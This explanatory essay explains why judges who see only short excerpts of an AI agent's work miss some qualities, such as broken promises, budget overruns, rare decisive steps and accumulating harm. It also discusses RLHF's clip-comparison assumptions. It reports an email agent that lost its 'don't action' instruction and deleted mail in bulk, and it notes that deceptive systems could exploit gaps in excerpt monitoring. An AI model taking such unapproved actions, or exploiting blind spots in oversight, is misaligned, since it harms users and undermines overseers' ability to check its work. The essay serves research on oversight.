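# Behaviours whose quality cannot be seen in any short excerpt

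## What a short excerpt can and cannot show

Much of the evaluation and training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems depends on a person or another AI model judging the quality of what a system did, often from a short excerpt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an experiment in training systems from human judgement, contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long. AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, can now work for hours on one assignment, and judges often lack the time to read everything they did. A short excerpt is enough to judge some kinds of behaviour, but others turn out good or bad only over a long stretch, such as a plan whose benefits come late or advice whose effect shows weeks afterwards.

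In a year of piano lessons, the *trajectory* is the complete record of what the teacher heard and did, in order. A *step* is one action together with the response to it, such as a correction and the pupil's next attempt. A parent who listens at the door for five minutes hears an *excerpt*, a consecutive part of the trajectory much shorter than the whole, and acts as the *judge* when forming an opinion from it. The *outcome* is the state of the world once the behaviour has ended, such as whether the child can play the following summer. Five minutes is long enough for the parent to hear whether the teacher is patient, but the parent can learn very little from it about whether the teacher introduced the pieces in an order that builds technique.

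An AI case comes from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw sorting her email. As Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported, the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then pointed the agent at her real inbox and told it to suggest deletions but, in her words, "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced her account of what followed. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a process in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and the instruction disappeared in the shortening. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. A judge who saw only a few of those commands would see an agent tidying an inbox. The fault lies in their relation to a sentence many steps earlier. (An excerpt from the last few minutes would give it away for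 another reason, since it would include Yue's messages ordering the agent to stop.)

The outcome is also distinct from what the agent writes about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Invisible qualities

In a given environment, a way of behaving makes some runs more likely than others. Cutting k consecutive steps from a random place in a random run therefore gives a distribution of k-step excerpts. A quality is *invisible in excerpts of length k* if two ways of behaving produce the same distribution of k-step excerpts but differ in that quality.

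The definition does not involve a judge, and it depends on k, since a quality that is invisible at ten steps can be obvious at a hundred. Computer science has a similar concept for strings of letters. *Sublinear-Time Language Recognition and Decision by One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (2019) calls a set of words "locally testable" if, for some fixed k, the substrings of length k in a word determine whether the word belongs to the set.

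A small example proves that some qualities cannot be seen in any short excerpt. Two systems each produce runs of 50 steps. At step 1 the system promises a customer product X or product Y, at step 50 it delivers one of them, and the 48 steps between are the same in every run. Both systems promise each product in half their runs and deliver each product in half their runs. The reliable system always delivers the product it promised, while the unreliable system always delivers the other one.

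An excerpt of 49 steps or fewer cannot contain both step 1 and step 50. If it starts at step 1, it contains a promise, of X half the time and of Y half the time, followed by routine steps. If it ends at step 50, it contains routine steps followed by a delivery, again of X half the time and of Y half the time. Any other excerpt contains only routine steps. This is true of both systems, so their distributions of excerpts are identical, and any judge who sees only these excerpts will give both systems the same distribution of verdicts. A judge asked which system produced a set of excerpts can do no better than chance, even with a million excerpts, each from a different run. The difficulty disappears at 50 steps, because a single excerpt can then contain both the promise and the delivery.

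The same holds for every system between these extremes. Suppose X is promised in half of all runs, and let q be the share of runs in which the delivery matches the promise. The chance of seeing X delivered is then ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is, so the excerpts carry no information about q.

The proof depends on three details that real cases may lack. The first is the even split. If a system promises X in 90% of its runs and delivers X in 90% of its runs, a judge could work out from separate excerpts that it kept at least 80% of its promises. The second is that each excerpt comes from a different run. A judge who knew that an opening and an ending came from the same run would see any broken promise. The third is that the middle of the run contains no trace of the promise. An order slip at step 25 naming the product would let a judge link the opening to the ending using excerpts of 26 steps.

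Genetics has a natural version of this example. People carry two copies of most genes, and a recessive disease appears when both copies are faulty. Two damaging variants on the same copy leave the other copy working, while one on each copy causes illness. Conventional sequencing reads DNA in pieces of about 100 to 300 bases, and pieces shorter than the distance between the variants cannot show which arrangement a person has. *Advanced phasing techniques in congenital skin diseases* (Natsuga, 2024) describes the healthy mother of a patient with an inherited blistering disease. She had two damaging variants in the relevant gene, 19,000 bases apart, and only sequencing much longer pieces or testing family members could establish that both were on the same copy. Other variants in between sometimes link the short pieces, as the order slip does, but Natsuga calls this uncommon.

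Knowing that all the excerpts come from one run does not always help either. *Optimal Assembly for High Throughput Shotgun Sequencing* (Bresler, Bresler and Tse, 2013) studies when short reads are enough to reconstruct a DNA sequence. Suppose two long passages alternate in the order A, B, A, B. If no read spans the repeats, a second sequence with the two stretches from A to B swapped is equally likely to produce the same reads. Below a critical read length, no number of reads allows reliable reconstruction. Slightly above it, for typical DNA, reads that cover the whole sequence are enough. In human chromosome 19, the longest alternating repeats are 2,248 bases long. An agent's log could have the same structure if the same routine passages recur between promises and deliveries.

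Scoring each step separately and adding the scores also fails. Suppose promising X, promising Y, delivering X and delivering Y earn a, b, c and d points. The two honest runs total a + c and b + d, and the two dishonest runs total a + d and b + c. Each pair sums to a + b + c + d, so no choice of points puts both honest runs above both dishonest ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result for reinforcement learning, the training of systems by numerical reward. It shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by any step-by-step reward function. One such task is "always move the same direction" on a grid, when the reward depends on the current position and move but not on the history. The obvious fix is to include the earlier direction in the record of each step.

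A similar ambiguity arises when people give feedback on behaviour they see only in part. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that different underlying goals can then lead to exactly the same feedback. It gives an example in which a system pursues a goal that fits the feedback but performs badly on the true goal.

Average measures make these failures easy to overlook. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) showed that a predictor using only the most recent observations does well on average whenever the past holds a limited amount of information about the future, however far apart the linked parts are. In the promise example, that amount is one bit. Forgetting the promise adds one bit of error at the delivery, which averages to a fiftieth of a bit per step. The paper concludes that average error is a poor measure where long-range links matter. It mentions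 the short film *Sunspring*, whose script, written by a neural network, has mostly sensible sentences but no plot.

### Qualities that excerpts do show

Random excerpts give an unbiased estimate of a quality that is an average over short stretches, such as how often a clerk is rude, and more excerpts make the estimate more precise. Psychologists have tested this with "thin slices" of recorded human behaviour, typically under five minutes long. *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* (Murphy and Hall, 2021) reviews these tests and finds that gaze, nods and smiles in short slices correlate moderately to strongly with those in the full recording. Ratings of rapport in three one-minute slices of a 15-minute medical interview correlated with each other at 0.60 to 0.82. Across five studies and 33 outcome variables, two-minute slices predicted outcomes nearly as well as the full five minutes.

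Speaking time did badly because one slice hardly predicts another. But speaking time is a sum, so enough random slices would recover it. Having too few excerpts is a less serious problem than studying a behaviour that no excerpt can show. It is harder to tell which problem affected a study of mothers playing with their deaf children. Three-minute slices misrepresented the 18-minute sessions, and Burgess, Costantini and colleagues (2023) note in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Thin Slice Sampling for Parent–Infant Interactions* that six-minute slices did too. The misrepresented measures were contingencies, meaning how one person's looks and sounds depend on the other's. The slices may have failed because contingencies are relations between events, like that between a promise and its delivery, but changes in the play over the 18 minutes could also explain the result.

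### Why excerpt judgements fail

Sometimes the evidence is absent from what the judge sees. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. In one kind of fault, the agent issues a refund without the required eligibility check, and the customer gets the same reply as in a correct run. A language model that saw only the request and the final reply (a partial view, though not a consecutive excerpt) flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of four types that leave the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching fault-free runs exactly as often, so it could not tell the two apart. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs.

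In other cases the excerpt contains the evidence, but its importance depends on something outside the excerpt. The deletions in Yue's inbox are one example. Another comes from *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. A judging model scored the step of opening the microwave 0.20 out of 1 when the record stopped at that step, and 0.76 when the record included the rest of the run. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing why agents do what they do, reports that the causes of a behaviour often lie far from the behaviour.

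A judge can also miss evidence that is in the excerpt, even when the excerpt includes all the context needed to recognise it. Judges that see the full text make the same mistake. Mohammadi's step-checking model, for example, usually failed to flag promises that the agent had made up.

Only absent evidence limits what a judge can tell from an excerpt in principle. An oversight calls for a more careful judge. Missing context can often be fixed by a sentence of background (pasting Yue's instruction above the excerpt would have been enough) or by a judge who knows that heating a mug requires a microwave. The boundary between missing context and absent evidence is not perfectly sharp. If the missing context could equally well have been one thing or its opposite, and nobody supplies it, then the judge lacks the evidence to decide, as with the promise and the delivery.

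### Neighbouring problems

Some work is hard to judge even when read in full. Anthropic observes, for example, that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive.

Deception is also a separate matter, because it requires an intention to mislead. The unreliable system needs no such intention, since a database error that swaps X and Y would produce the same behaviour. A deceptive system could exploit the gap between promise and delivery, but a short excerpt can show many lies, such as a message confirming a booking directly after the booking has failed.

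Length makes a trajectory hard to judge from excerpts when its quality depends on how distant parts fit together. An agent that translates 10,000 unrelated product labels also leaves a very long trajectory, but each translation can be judged on its own, so a random sample of 400 gives the error rate to within about five percentage points.

### Ways of coping

The most direct response is to test agents on tasks long enough for the quality to appear, either from start to finish or in stages that begin from prepared intermediate states (checkpoints). A judge can read the complete trajectory, but this takes longer and the judge may still miss things. If the trajectory is too long to read, the judge can use a summary, which helps only if it includes both the promise and the delivery. Outcome feedback rates only the end state. Its weakness, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey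 of how to trace results back to individual decisions, is that one final score does not show which choice mattered. When the outcome is months away, an early measurement (a surrogate) can be used in its place, provided that it predicts the late result.

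## Task properties that hide quality from excerpts

Some properties of a task can hide the quality of the work from a judge who reads only an excerpt. A promise can be far from its delivery, consequences can arrive late, a limit can apply to a total, the step that decides the result can be rare, and some qualities belong to a set of runs rather than to any single run. A long task often has several of these properties at once, and for some of them a longer excerpt does not help at all.

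### Late consequences and required order

A step has late consequences when its effect on the result appears only many steps later. Order matters when a step is useful only after another one, as when a decorator must let plaster dry before painting it. In both cases, a judge who sees the step but not what follows may credit the wrong things.

Liu and colleagues worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands such as "go to" and "take". They compared a judge's scores for opening a microwave with and without the rest of the run. Some tasks, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, have two requirements that the agent can meet in either order. Others have a fixed order, so an agent asked to put a heated mug on a table must heat the mug first. The researchers tested three "decision models", which return a choice or a score instead of text, and three set-ups of general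 language models that answered the same questions. Each served as both an actor, choosing the next action, and a judge, scoring actions in recorded runs.

As actors, all six models did worse when the order was fixed. JEV, one of the decision models, completed 70.8% of the two-object tasks but only 14.7% of the ordered ones. In many failures, the agent stood at the table with a cold mug and put it down without heating it. The researchers collected 116 such moments and shortened the goal, for example from "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug". The probability JEV gave to steps towards the required change rose from 14.6% to 77.6%. So JEV could identify the right step, but it favoured an easier requirement when the goal included one. A general reminder to consider dependencies changed the six models' success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points.

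For the judging tests, the researchers varied what the judge saw. In the *prefix view*, the record stopped at the action, before the environment's response. A prefix shows more than most excerpts because it includes everything from the start of the run. In the *hindsight view*, the judge saw the whole trajectory, with any explicit success label hidden. The researchers also varied the question, asking either whether the task would succeed after the action or whether the action had helped towards the goal.

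In one run the goal was a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug in the cabinet cold at step 6, took it out again, heated it at step 10 and put it back at step 12. JEV gave these scores when asked whether each action helped:

| Step | Prefix view | With the immediate response | Hindsight view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 6. Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
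| 7. Take the mug back | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8. Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9. Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10. Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

From the prefix alone, the mistake of putting the mug in the cabinet cold looks like the best step in the table, and it looks even better once the environment confirms that the mug is there. The score for opening the microwave rises to 0.66 when the judge can see the heating that follows. Even with hindsight, though, the cold placement, which the agent had to undo, scores higher than the walk to the microwave.

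The prefix is enough to judge the second look around. The look just before it returned the same view, so these two steps show that the repeat was useless, and the score hardly changes with how much of the run the judge sees.

A judge who remembered that heating a mug requires a microwave would not have needed hindsight for step 9 either. But a judge who has only the prefix cannot predict other late consequences. For example, nobody can tell from the first week of a software project whether the chosen database will cope with a feature the customer requests in the tenth week.

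When actions are judged in hindsight, the run's ending can influence the score of every step before it. All six judges gave higher average scores in hindsight to the actions that successful runs took from the 116 difficult moments, but a judge that simply marked up every step of a successful run would do the same. In 462 runs judged in hindsight, JEV scored actions that achieved a subgoal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing when asked whether the action helped, but only 0.05 higher when asked whether the task would succeed. All steps of a run share one outcome, so the second question has the same answer for all of them.

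Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model, adding them to the usual reward for the final result. With scores based on hindsight and the question about helping, the trained model completed 82.9% of ALFWorld tasks, against 72.8% with the final result alone. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 71.4% and 56.8%. Scores from the prefix view, which lacks hindsight, also helped, giving 78% to 79% in ALFWorld. The advantage of hindsight was largest on the ordered tasks, where hindsight with the question about helping reached 86.8% and beat the other three combinations of view and question by 6.9 to 16.2 points. The figures for the final result alone came from an earlier paper, not a new run. No run was longer than 30 actions, so the size of the gain on work lasting hours is unknown.

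### Agreement between distant parts

Some qualities depend on how distant parts of a piece of work relate, such as whether the figure in a report's summary matches the one in its appendix. Long fiction is convenient for measuring these distances because a researcher can record where each of two contradictory passages occurs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave language models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had another model search the results for pairs of contradictory passages. Passages that contradicted each other about geography were on average 31.0% of the story's length apart, and those that did so about dates and times were 29.7% apart. In a 9,000-word story, 31% is about 2,800 words. If one passage puts a river north of the village and another, 2,800 words later, puts it to the south, a reader with a 1,000-word excerpt will see at most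 one of them, and each reads well alone.

The two passages that reveal a slip in narrative perspective, such as a change from "she" to "I", were only 4.7% of the story apart, or about 420 words. A 1,000-word excerpt can contain both, but only if it begins at one of about 580 of the roughly 8,000 possible starting points (7%). A reader with such an excerpt can see the slip without the rest of the story. Some faults are visible in even less text, such as a lady taking out her iPhone in a story set in Victorian London.

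The measured distances depend on what the checking model found. It detected 550 of 1,000 errors planted in other stories, while two professional web novelists detected 171. The novelists received a dollar per story and finished 200 stories in two days, so haste probably explains some of their result. If the checker overlooks distant pairs more often than close ones, the true distances are larger than the published ones.

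Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the test to stories of 100,000 words. They counted contradictions only in about the last 10,000 words, checking them against everything before, so the counted stretch stayed about the same size as the earlier text grew. When the model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote chapter by chapter from an outline and a running summary, the count rose from 6.7 per 10,000 words in the shortest stories to 9.4 in the longest. The best models in Li and colleagues' test had fewer than one, but a different model judged the stories, so the counts are mainly useful for comparisons within each study.

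Wan and Chen's remedy was to have the writing model keep structured notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, such as a planted clue. With these notes and tools for looking up earlier chapters, the count was 6.8 in the shortest stories and 7.2 in the longest. The notes bring a distant fact close to the passage that depends on it. A judge could use the same notes. Given an excerpt from the final chapter and an accurate list of unresolved threads, the judge could see which ones the author had forgotten.

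Reports are also hard to judge from excerpts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, say that a judge of long documents has to assess overall organisation, consistency between sections and coverage of subtopics. They found that earlier tests of judging models used texts averaging between 94 and 446 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while their own texts average about 9,250. Coverage is especially hard to judge, because a subtopic missing from the excerpt may appear ten pages later. A reader can still tell from an excerpt whether a paragraph misreads the table directly above it.

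### Limits on totals and harm that builds up

A budget, deadline or weight limit applies to a whole run, so a run can violate it even if no single step looks wrong.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 130 euros and makes two purchases far apart in a run, each costing 40 or 80 euros. A careful agent always buys one cheap item and one expensive item, spending 120. A careless agent buys two cheap items in half its runs and two expensive items in the other half, spending 80 or 160. If the careful agent buys the cheap item first in half its runs, then for both agents, each purchase costs 40 in half the runs and 80 in the rest. The agents therefore look the same in excerpts that show only one purchase, and their average spending is also the same. But only the careless agent exceeds the budget, which it does in half its runs.

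An excerpt can also make a good decision look bad. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 travel tasks, in which an agent plans a multi-day trip to the minute, and 120 shopping tasks with budgets and coupons. In the shopping tasks, a more expensive item sometimes makes the whole basket cheaper by unlocking a discount. A judge who saw only the agent choosing a more expensive shirt would call it wasteful. Other requirements in the benchmark concern a single choice. If the traveller wants a three-star hotel with a washing machine, a judge needs to see only the booking step and the hotel's description.

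The best model tested, GPT-5.2, scored an average of 85.8 out of 100 for its travel plans, but only 35.0% of the plans met every requirement. Most of this gap follows arithmetically from requiring a plan to pass every check, though Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of combining correct actions into a coherent plan. The score averages two parts: eight groups of checks on whether the plan is feasible, which the model passed 88.5% of the time, and one check on the traveller's own wishes, which it passed 83.3% of the time. If all nine failed independently, 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or about 31%, of plans would pass everything. The result shows how often a plan that is mostly right, and would look right in most excerpts, fails as a whole, but it does not show that totals are harder than other requirements.

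Agents themselves lose track of totals. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes "constraint drift", in which a planning model gets worse at keeping to an overall budget as intermediate results accumulate in its context. *BAGEN* (2026) tested how well five leading models keep track of a budget during a task and found them too optimistic and slow to recognise failure. An agent's statement in the log that it is comfortably within budget is therefore weak evidence. A running total computed by the software is much better evidence, and if the log includes one, the last few steps are enough to judge whether the agent kept to its budget.

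Harm can build up in the same way. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses its title as the name for sequences in which every action appears safe in its immediate context but the whole breaks a safety rule. In its example, an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and later leaks them in an email. A two-step excerpt shows the leak if the email directly follows the reading, but if forty routine steps separate them, a short excerpt shows the agent only reading a file or sending a message. Deliberate misuse can also have this structure, when a person divides a harmful project into requests that each look acceptable.

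Harm from conversations with an assistant may build up slowly. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the replies keep confirming one interpretation, and the user finds it harder to consider others. A reply that told the user to cut off all their friends, by contrast, could be recognised as harmful on its own. The example is an illustration, not a finding, and they say that repeated reassurance can also do good. They add that even the full chat history would not show whether the replies did harm, because their effect depends on how the user interprets them and whom else the user talks to.

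### Rare decisive steps

Sometimes a single step decides the result, such as when an agent runs a command that overwrites the only copy of a file. A judge can assess that step only if the excerpt includes it.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and one of them is decisive. An excerpt of 20 consecutive steps can start at 981 places. Unless the decisive step is near the beginning or end of the run, 20 of those excerpts include it, so a random excerpt has a 20/981 chance of including it, or about 2%. With ten excerpts drawn independently, the chance that at least one includes it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. To reach 95%, a judge would need about 150 excerpts, which add up to 3,000 steps of reading, three times the length of the run.

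Ten clean excerpts should therefore reassure a judge only slightly. A judge who began with even odds that the run contained a fatal step should still put the chance at about 45% after reading them. Unlike in the case of the two purchases, a short excerpt can contain the evidence here, and a judge who keeps reading will eventually find it.

The judge must also recognise the step, which can be the harder part. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a coding agent's failed attempts to fix real software bugs and restarted the agent many times from intermediate points in each attempt. The share of restarts that succeeded measures the agent's chance of success from that point. In one run, 9 of 32 restarts succeeded from just before step 6, and none of 32 succeeded from just after it. Step 6 was a file search that turned the agent's attention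 to the wrong part of the code.

Across 47 failed runs, the decisive step, where the agent's chance of success dropped most, was usually just as unremarkable. In 81% of cases the agent only read something at that step, but reading made up 75% of all steps. The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through. Runs averaged 61 steps, and a random 20-step excerpt from a run of that length would include the decisive step about 40% of the time, so the main obstacle was not that excerpts would rarely contain it. Four leading language models that read the entire transcripts named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. Part of that low score reflects error in the restart method used to locate the step, which identified the exact step in only 28% of simulated repetitions. A more reliable result is that the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at all at 64 of 95 steps the models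 blamed.

Many failures have no single decisive step. In 17 of the 47 runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the decline in the agent's chance of success, while in the other 30 that chance fell gradually over several steps. Even a run of gradual decline can have a critical step under the definition in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming that everything afterwards went correctly. An early mistake can therefore be critical even if the agent would have failed anyway, so this definition and the one based on drops can identify different steps in the same run.

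A rare step causes little trouble when the judge knows where to look. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failed runs on airline and retail tasks. For the smaller of two agents, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 88% of the time on the airline tasks and 96% on the retail tasks. Some of these runs had only one step, but in the longer ones the decisive step also came at or very near the end. The same rule would do badly on Who&When, another collection of failed runs, where the decisive step comes on average 46% of the way through the hand-written cases and 37% of the way through the rest.

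### Qualities of many runs together

Even a complete trajectory can be too short, because reliability, variety and equal treatment are properties of a set of runs.

Two booking agents can each succeed in 50% of runs but differ in consistency. One always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. A test with one run per task gives both a score of about 50%. If each task is run 20 times, the first agent succeeds every time on half the tasks, and the second does so on about one task in a million.

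In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 507 business tasks, such as changing a reservation or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The gap between the models was about nine points on single attempts and about thirty on all 20. If Claude Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on fewer than one task in a thousand, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3's failures were more scattered, which makes them harder for a user to anticipate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that an agent can reach the same result every time while its route or cost varies, and measures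 those separately.

One run is enough to prove that a failure is possible. If an agent refunds the wrong customer once, we know it can happen, and we need more runs only to estimate how often.

Sameness is invisible in a single output for a different reason. The fault is the resemblance between outputs, so a reader has to compare several to see it. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Given the same prompt for a haiku about prison, two models from different companies began with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine", and a reader who saw only one of these lines would have no reason to object to it.

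Whether answers count as too similar depends on what they are compared with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and each other when they answer open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the paper's baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, even though any two answers to the same prompt share a subject. Among pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the original similarity threshold. Some excess similarity remained under the stricter comparison. This objection applies less to the poems, because a shared subject cannot explain why "light" turns up across 248 of them.

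The three words "in twilight's hush" opened 16.8% of the poems by one family of models. A judge who scored the poems one at a time would have missed this pattern even after reading every poem in full, though the same judge could easily spot a single poem that used "light" in every line. Very short excerpts were enough to reveal the pattern once the researchers put them side by side.

Detecting unequal treatment also requires a comparison, in this case between users who differ only in identity. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, studied how signs of identity in a user's writing affect the answers. Models recommended lower salaries to non-White job applicants than to White ones, and applied different standards of care to patients of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. Tone can differ too. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*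 (2026) found that two models gave every group access to career advice but framed it differently, though it describes this result as only indicative because it used 30 prompts per group. A salary recommendation that is a few thousand dollars too low looks reasonable in a single conversation, although one sentence would reveal the bias if it gave the applicant's ethnicity as the reason.

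## The assumption behind learning from short clips

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots to run and computer players to play Atari games by asking people which of two clips, each a second or two long, looked better. Their method assumes that the quality of a whole attempt is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and later work has shown where this assumption fails.

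### Training from pairs of clips

The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is a loop of three processes that run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to maximise the reward predicted by a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's runs and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal or says that they cannot be compared. The reward model learns from these judgements as they arrive, and the agent goes on learning from the new scores.

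The reward model gives each step a number. To predict which clip a person will prefer, it adds up the numbers in each clip and compares the sums R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Only the difference between the sums matters. Equal sums give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. (Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.) Training adjusts the numbers to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make slips even when the better clip is obvious.

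Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers themselves used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot, in under an hour, to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

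Christiano and colleagues used short clips to save human time. Earlier methods had asked people to compare whole trajectories, which took about ten times as much human time per comparison. Even with very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation, but beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip in that range, which on the robotics tasks was 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and single frames gave much worse results for the same number of comparisons.

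The agent never learned to beat the first level of one game, Qbert, from people's comparisons of short clips. The researchers suspected that the clips were confusing. When a program compared clips using the game's real score, the agent eventually did nearly as well as with ordinary training. The clips therefore probably contained enough evidence to learn the game, but people could not interpret it.

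Most later methods for learning from comparisons closely follow the 2017 formulation, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). When developers applied that formulation to language models such as ChatGPT, they replaced the video clip with a single reply.

### What the method assumes

The agent learns to do well over long runs that no person has watched from start to finish. For this to work, the quality of a run has to be the sum of the rewards for its steps, and people have to compare clips by the reward inside them. The reward for a step also has to depend only on the current state and action, where the "state" is the description of the situation that the reward model receives.

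Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every street it drives along and gains 50 for delivering a parcel. If raters judge short clips by these points, the reward model can learn the size of the street penalty relative to the delivery reward. It can then score a thousand-street route that nobody has seen.

Even then, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, adding a constant to every reward changes no predicted preference between clips of equal length, because both clips gain the same amount. But if the constant is two points, each street earns the van a point instead of costing one, so the van collects the most by driving forever and never delivering. The problem disappears if all runs have the same length, as in the 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings for a different reason, to avoid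 giving the agent a clue about the task.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

Knox and colleagues doubted that people judge a clip only by the reward inside it, which they call its *partial return*. They proposed that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V be the best total reward obtainable from a given state onwards. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

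regret = V(start) − [R(clip) + V(end)]

and the chance that a person prefers clip A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[regret(A) − regret(B)])

Suppose two vans start six streets from a customer and lose one point for each street they drive. Clip A shows one van driving two streets towards the customer, and clip B shows the other driving two streets away.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip | −2 | −2 |
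| Best total from the start, V(start) | −6 | −6 |
| Best total from the end, V(end) | −4 | −8 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial-return formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while the regret formula gives clip A a 98% chance. The two formulas can also favour different clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because its car has not hit anything yet.

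When outcomes depend partly on chance, the general formula compares each action's expected result with the expected result of the best available action. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

To test the two formulas, the researchers taught people a delivery game, with rewards expressed in dollars, and asked them to compare pairs of clips. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, which contradicts the premise that only the reward inside a clip counts. The regret formula's overall lead was modest: it gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Both formulas produced near-optimal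 driving when there were plenty of answers, but regret did so more often when there were few.

A hint of this had already appeared in the 2017 experiments. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better when trained on their judgements than on the game's own score.

If people do judge by regret, a short clip can reveal the quality of a much longer stretch of behaviour, but only because the rater works out what would happen after the clip ends. That is easy with a street map and much harder when the clip shows someone choosing a database at the start of a software project. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that raters with less expertise will be worse at recognising the best behaviour.

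Another option is to change how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried three ways to get raters to follow a chosen formula. Showing them the computed reward or regret of each clip worked well, but this requires knowing the true reward, which RLHF is supposed to discover. Training them to use the formula also worked. Changing only the question they were asked had a significant effect in some settings. In a follow-up where people had to apply their training to a new task, training on one of the formulas made no difference, perhaps because the exercise was tiring.

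### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Software built to assume partial return will misinterpret the answers of people who judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that the software then learns something close to each action's *advantage*, which is the negative of its regret. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Unlike a reward, which covers only the step itself, an advantage includes everything expected to follow from the action.

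Treating learned advantages as rewards does no lasting harm if the advantages are exact. The agent's total can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if the agent takes a best action at every step. Small errors can change this. Suppose the software gives each of four streets around a block a score of +0.05. Each lap then adds 0.2 to the agent's total, so it will circle the block forever. If every possible loop instead has a negative total, the agent will end its run even when the task is to keep going.

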